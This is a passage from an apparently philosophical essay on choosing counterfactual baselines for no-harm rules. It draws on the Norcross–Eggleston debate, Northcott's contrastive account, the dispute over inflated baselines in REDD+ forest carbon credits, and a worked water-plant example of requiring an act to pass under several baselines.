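They regard this flexibility as a strength, because no single default suits every case. But they have no general method for finding the right default for a given case, and neither do Beckers and colleagues, who expect reasonable people to disagree. An institution using either definition must therefore decide who chooses the default.

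### What each chooser knows and gains

The agent usually knows most about what it could have done and what it would have done next, but it also gains most from a comparison world in which things go badly. The contractor who buried waste near a family's well will choose his most careless rival as the replacement actor, and the operator who dosed the water badly will compare her dosing with doing nothing.

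The person affected knows what she gave up by relying on the agent, such as a taxi or a babysitter, and an outsider might never find this out. But she also has a reason to choose a comparison world in which things go well for her, since that strengthens her complaint. *Harm and Causation* (Northcott 2015) discusses someone who lives happily in one country but would have been even happier in another. Almost everyone is worse off than in some possible world, so a complainant who can pick any comparison can almost always find a harm.

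Someone who writes the rule in advance knows what usually goes wrong but not who will be involved, so she can't easily favour a particular person, though she can still favour a group. If a trade association writes the rule for contractors, its members know they will be the ones defending themselves. A town council has more balanced interests if the same residents pay for the water plant and drink the water.

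A judge knows what happened and usually has no stake in the outcome. But the judge learns about the comparison world mostly from two parties who each want a particular result. The operator also could not have known during her shift which baseline a judge would choose months later. It makes more sense for the rule to name the comparison world in advance and for the judge to work out what would have happened in it.

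### Letting the conversation decide

Norcross thinks that "this act harmed her" means the act left her worse off than the appropriate alternative would have, and that the conversation in which people discuss the act determines which alternative is appropriate. On his view, the fundamental facts are that the act turned out worse for her than one alternative and better than another, and there is no fundamental moral fact that it harmed her. He explains the case of the father who left his son half the estate in this way.

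Eggleston objects that Norcross's view makes the truth of an accusation depend on the wrong thing, namely what else people were discussing when it was made. Even if you knew everything about an act, its effects and what would have happened otherwise, you couldn't tell whether someone who called it harmful yesterday spoke truly until you learned about that conversation. Eggleston also doubts that competent speakers could have overlooked this feature of the word. Nobody seems to treat "harm" the way they treat "here", which they understand refers to different places. If one person says the weather here is great and another says it is awful, listeners know that both may be right.

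Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that it used to be just as hard to see that "polite" and "sacrilegious" depend on context, because many people thought the standards for both were universal. He adds that the awkward cases are rare. If he pokes Eggleston in the eye with a sharp stick, the poke will count as a harm in almost any conversation about it. And philosophers defend so many accounts of harm that, whichever is correct, most people have misunderstood the word.

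He also points out that Eggleston defends two baselines, inaction and absence, which can conflict. In the hundred-buttons case, a woman presses button 99 and spares a man a tiny part of his agony. Norcross adds a bystander called Back-Up, who wanders off when he sees her at the controls. If she had never been there, Back-Up would have pressed button 0 and the man would not have suffered. She has therefore benefited the man compared with her inaction, but harmed him compared with her absence.

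Norcross's replies are fairly convincing about how people use the word, but they don't show how to apply a rule when two people have different alternatives in mind. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong raises this problem. Suppose a woman rescues seven people from a burning building and could have saved up to ten, at growing risk to herself. One speaker calls her act good because nobody could reasonably expect more. Another calls it bad because she should have saved all ten. Norcross compares them to two people who disagree about whether a basketball player is tall because they have different standards of height, and each can be right by his own standard. That doesn't help a court, which has to decide whether somebody broke the rule.

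A prohibition that depended on the conversation would also be easy to manipulate. According to Eggleston, Norcross thinks one major influence on the comparison is how much the speakers focus on a particular alternative. The contractor's lawyer would then have good reason to describe the careless rival at length. And when the operator is deciding how to dose the water at one in the morning, she has no conversation from which to learn what the rule requires.

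Norcross could accept all this, because he thinks harm has no role in fundamental moral thinking. His view also suggests a solution. If "harm" is incomplete without a comparison, whoever writes the rule can specify the comparison in its text before anyone acts.

Northcott's account shows what the text would have to contain. He says that a person suffers harm when two conditions hold:

1. Event c, rather than c*, causes outcome e, rather than e*.
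2. The person is worse off in e than in e*.

The starred terms are the contrasts. Socrates sipped hemlock and died. Sipping the hemlock harmed him compared with sipping wine, but not compared with gulping the hemlock. Northcott thinks "harm" is relative to the contrasts, but that once somebody specifies them, a claim of harm is as objective as any other claim about what would have happened.

In ordinary life, people usually rely on norms to choose the comparison. If a friend agrees to look after your plants and lets them die, she has harmed you. Nobody expected the Queen of England to water them, so she hasn't harmed you by not doing so. The norm may concern what is usual, what is morally required or how something is supposed to function. These can conflict. The factory that has always polluted the river is doing what is usual for it, but not what is morally required. A rule that relies on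 norms therefore has to specify which kind it uses.

A no-harm rule must also specify when to measure the outcome. Northcott discusses the hero of the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*, who shatters his legs in an accident and receives bionic ones that let him run faster than before. The accident harmed him if we measure his well-being the next day, but benefited him if we measure it after the operation.

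### Forest projects that wrote their own baselines

The market in carbon credits shows what can happen when agents set their own baselines. Under a scheme called REDD+, a project that protects a tropical forest earns credits for the clearing it prevents. Each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, and companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. In simplified form:

credits = (forest loss in the baseline − actual forest loss) × tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare

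Suppose a forest project loses 300 hectares to clearing, and each cleared hectare releases 250 tonnes. The developer earns 175,000 credits if it predicted a loss of 1,000 hectares without the project, but only 12,500 if it predicted 350. Nobody can observe how much forest would have been lost without the project, so the developer can earn more by predicting more clearing.

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, checked the baselines of 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries, all certified by Verra, the largest certifier of carbon credits. For each site, they combined other areas of forest in the same country under similar pressure into a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture whose forest loss had tracked the site's before the project began. They then compared the two over the following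 years. After they dropped the sites with poor matches, 26 remained, and only six of these showed evidence of less clearing than their controls.

They also estimated average effects, using two different ways of selecting the control areas. The percentages compare the estimated reduction with the clearing that developers had predicted:

| Region | Clearing predicted without the projects, hectares a year | Estimated reduction, first set of controls | Estimated reduction, second set |
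|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 3,661 | 686 (19%) | 1,269 (35%) |
| Colombia | 2,550 | 49 (2%) | 137 (5%) |
| Congo, Tanzania and Zambia | 2,700 | 412 (15%) | 258 (10%) |

The estimates for Colombia and Africa were too uncertain to rule out no effect at all.

West and colleagues could calculate credits for the 18 projects that had published enough about their baselines. The developers had expected these projects to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. With the controls as the baseline, only 5.5 million of those, or 6.2%, would represent real reductions. By November 2021 the projects had issued 62 million credits, and buyers had already used at least 14.6 million of them to offset emissions.

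*Science* published the final version, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, in August 2023, with the same main finding. A commentary in that issue, *Forest carbon offsets are failing*, concluded that such offsetting was making climate change worse.

Baselines can be too high even when developers are honest. West and colleagues give three possible explanations: developers may have relied on alarming past trends that no longer held, the rules usually fixed a baseline for ten years even if conditions changed, and some developers may have inflated their predictions to sell more credits. An earlier study by West and others found that baselines in Brazil were too high because the government had sharply reduced clearing after 2004, but the six countries in the later study had no comparable national decline. Poor forecasting alone should have made some baselines too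 low, but projects may tend to start where clearing has just peaked, which would make even honest forecasts too high.

### How much the critics change

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the *Science* paper to be retracted or heavily revised. Several work for the company Space Intelligence, and one sits on a Verra advisory group. They have three main objections.

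One is that the satellite data miss some clearing and report some that never happened. If the satellites detect a share D of real clearing and wrongly report a share F of standing forest as cleared, then for two areas of equal size:

measured difference = true difference × (D − F)

In the drier parts of Africa, Mitchard and colleagues put D at 0.19 and F at 0.08, so only 11% of a project's real effect would show up. In wet tropical forest the figures are 0.83 and 0.002, so 83% would show up. By one of the study's estimates, the African projects prevented 16% of the predicted clearing. Dividing by 0.11 gives about 145%, which would mean the projects prevented far more clearing than their developers had predicted. The correction for dry forest is therefore probably too large for these projects as a group, though the satellite data may still hide a real effect.

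Their objection to the controls is more serious. One project protects rainforest in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but three of its four control areas are savanna woodland. The project was meant to stop a logging concession from becoming active, yet none of the control areas contained one. Mitchard and colleagues applied two stricter tests of whether each control tracked its site before the project began, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. When they removed one filter from the method, the result reversed for seven sites. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less clearing than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

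They also found two errors in how the study calculated credits. It compared real reductions with the credits developers had predicted, instead of the smaller number they later issued, and used the wrong totals for baseline clearing. Correcting both errors raises the share of credits backed by real reductions from 6.1% to 9.8%.

The corrected share is still below a tenth. The poor controls make the figure for any single project unreliable, but neither they nor the correction gives any reason to think that the developers' predictions were right. Mitchard and colleagues accept that some projects may have issued too many credits. Another research group, whose work West and colleagues discuss, found that project sites lost 0.2% of their forest a year while matched areas lost 0.4%. That is a real benefit, but West and colleagues say it is much smaller than the projects claimed. There is good evidence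 that the self-chosen baselines were too generous, but much weaker evidence about how generous any particular one was.

The dispute also shows the risk of choosing the baseline afterwards. West and colleagues had no credits to sell, but their results still depended heavily on which control areas they picked.

Third World Network reports that Verra disputed press claims that many of its credits were worthless and questioned the study's method, but acknowledged room for improvement. On November 27, 2023, Verra published new rules under which it manages baseline setting itself. The rules do not require projects to link to a government programme.

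### Fixing, moving and publishing the choice

Fixing the baseline in advance stops an agent from picking a comparison that suits it after seeing the outcome. The forest developers also did this, for ten years at a time, so it is not enough on its own. A drafter should therefore fix the method for setting the baseline and let the figures change. For a forest, the rule could specify how to choose control areas and then use whatever clearing happens there. For the water plant, it could specify "the deputy on that night's rota, working from the current manual", instead of recording in January that a deputy would make 4 people ill.

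A baseline that moves with events has its own weaknesses. West and colleagues note that some sites may have no good match, and that long projects may outlast their control areas. Someone could also damage the control areas on purpose to make a project look better.

Having someone else set the baseline removes the agent's most direct opportunity to inflate it. This helps only if the new chooser doesn't share the agent's interest. Verra's new rules take the task away from developers, but a certifier that earns a fee on every credit would also gain from generous baselines. West and colleagues favour baselines set by government agencies, which they think would leave less room for manipulation and make it harder for a project to take credit when public policy prevented the clearing. Yet a government that wants investment in its forests also has a reason to predict heavy clearing. An outside chooser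 will still need the agent's data, so a rule should oblige the agent to hand over all of it, including data that weaken its case.

Publishing the baseline lets others check it. Nine of the 27 forest projects had not published enough for West and colleagues to assess their credits. Mitchard and colleagues could find the errors in West and colleagues' study because its tables were public. But a developer who knows in advance which neighbouring forest is the control could cut down trees there to make the project look better. The rule could require the method to be published at the start and the list of control areas only once the results are in.

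### Passing under several baselines

A rule can also require an act to cause no harm under each of several baselines, so that an agent gains nothing by arguing for the most convenient one. The woman's act of pressing button 99 while Back-Up is nearby would pass under the inaction baseline but fail under the absence baseline, so the rule would forbid it.

The table applies this test to the water plant. Suppose again that 40 people would fall ill if the operator did nothing, 4 if her deputy took over, 2 if she dosed correctly and none if the town had never created her post. Assume also that anyone who would fall ill in one case would also fall ill in every case with more patients.

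| What the operator does | Ill in fact | Harm, inaction | Harm, replacement | Harm, duty | Harm, absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeps through her shift | 40 | 0 | 36 | 38 | 40 |
| Doses badly | 10 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Doses as well as her deputy would | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Doses correctly | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A rule that uses only the inaction baseline permits everything in the table. If the operator must also pass under the replacement baseline, the rule forbids sleeping on shift and dosing badly. Her employer could weaken the rule by hiring a deputy who would make 15 people ill, because the bad dose would then pass under both baselines. Adding the duty baseline, which compares her with an operator who doses correctly, prevents this. The duty baseline also forbids her from doing only as well as her deputy.

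If absence is added as a comparison, the rule forbids even the correct dose, because the 2 people who still fall ill would have stayed well on the town's old supply. She then cannot obey the rule. Richens and colleagues' two treatments raise the same problem, because every option, including no treatment, harms some patients compared with another. A doctor who had to pass under all three comparisons would have no permitted option. Richens and colleagues considered using the largest harm over all possible defaults, but found this undesirable in every example they examined.

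Adding a baseline can make the rule stricter but never more lenient, so anyone who may add one after the event can turn almost any act into a violation. The drafter therefore has to fix the list of baselines in advance and check that the agent will always have a way to comply. The operator will have one if the list contains inaction, replacement and duty. Her report could still record harm measured against the absence baseline without counting it as a breach. The council would then learn that 2 people fell ill who would have been well on the old supply, even though the operator had done her job perfectly.
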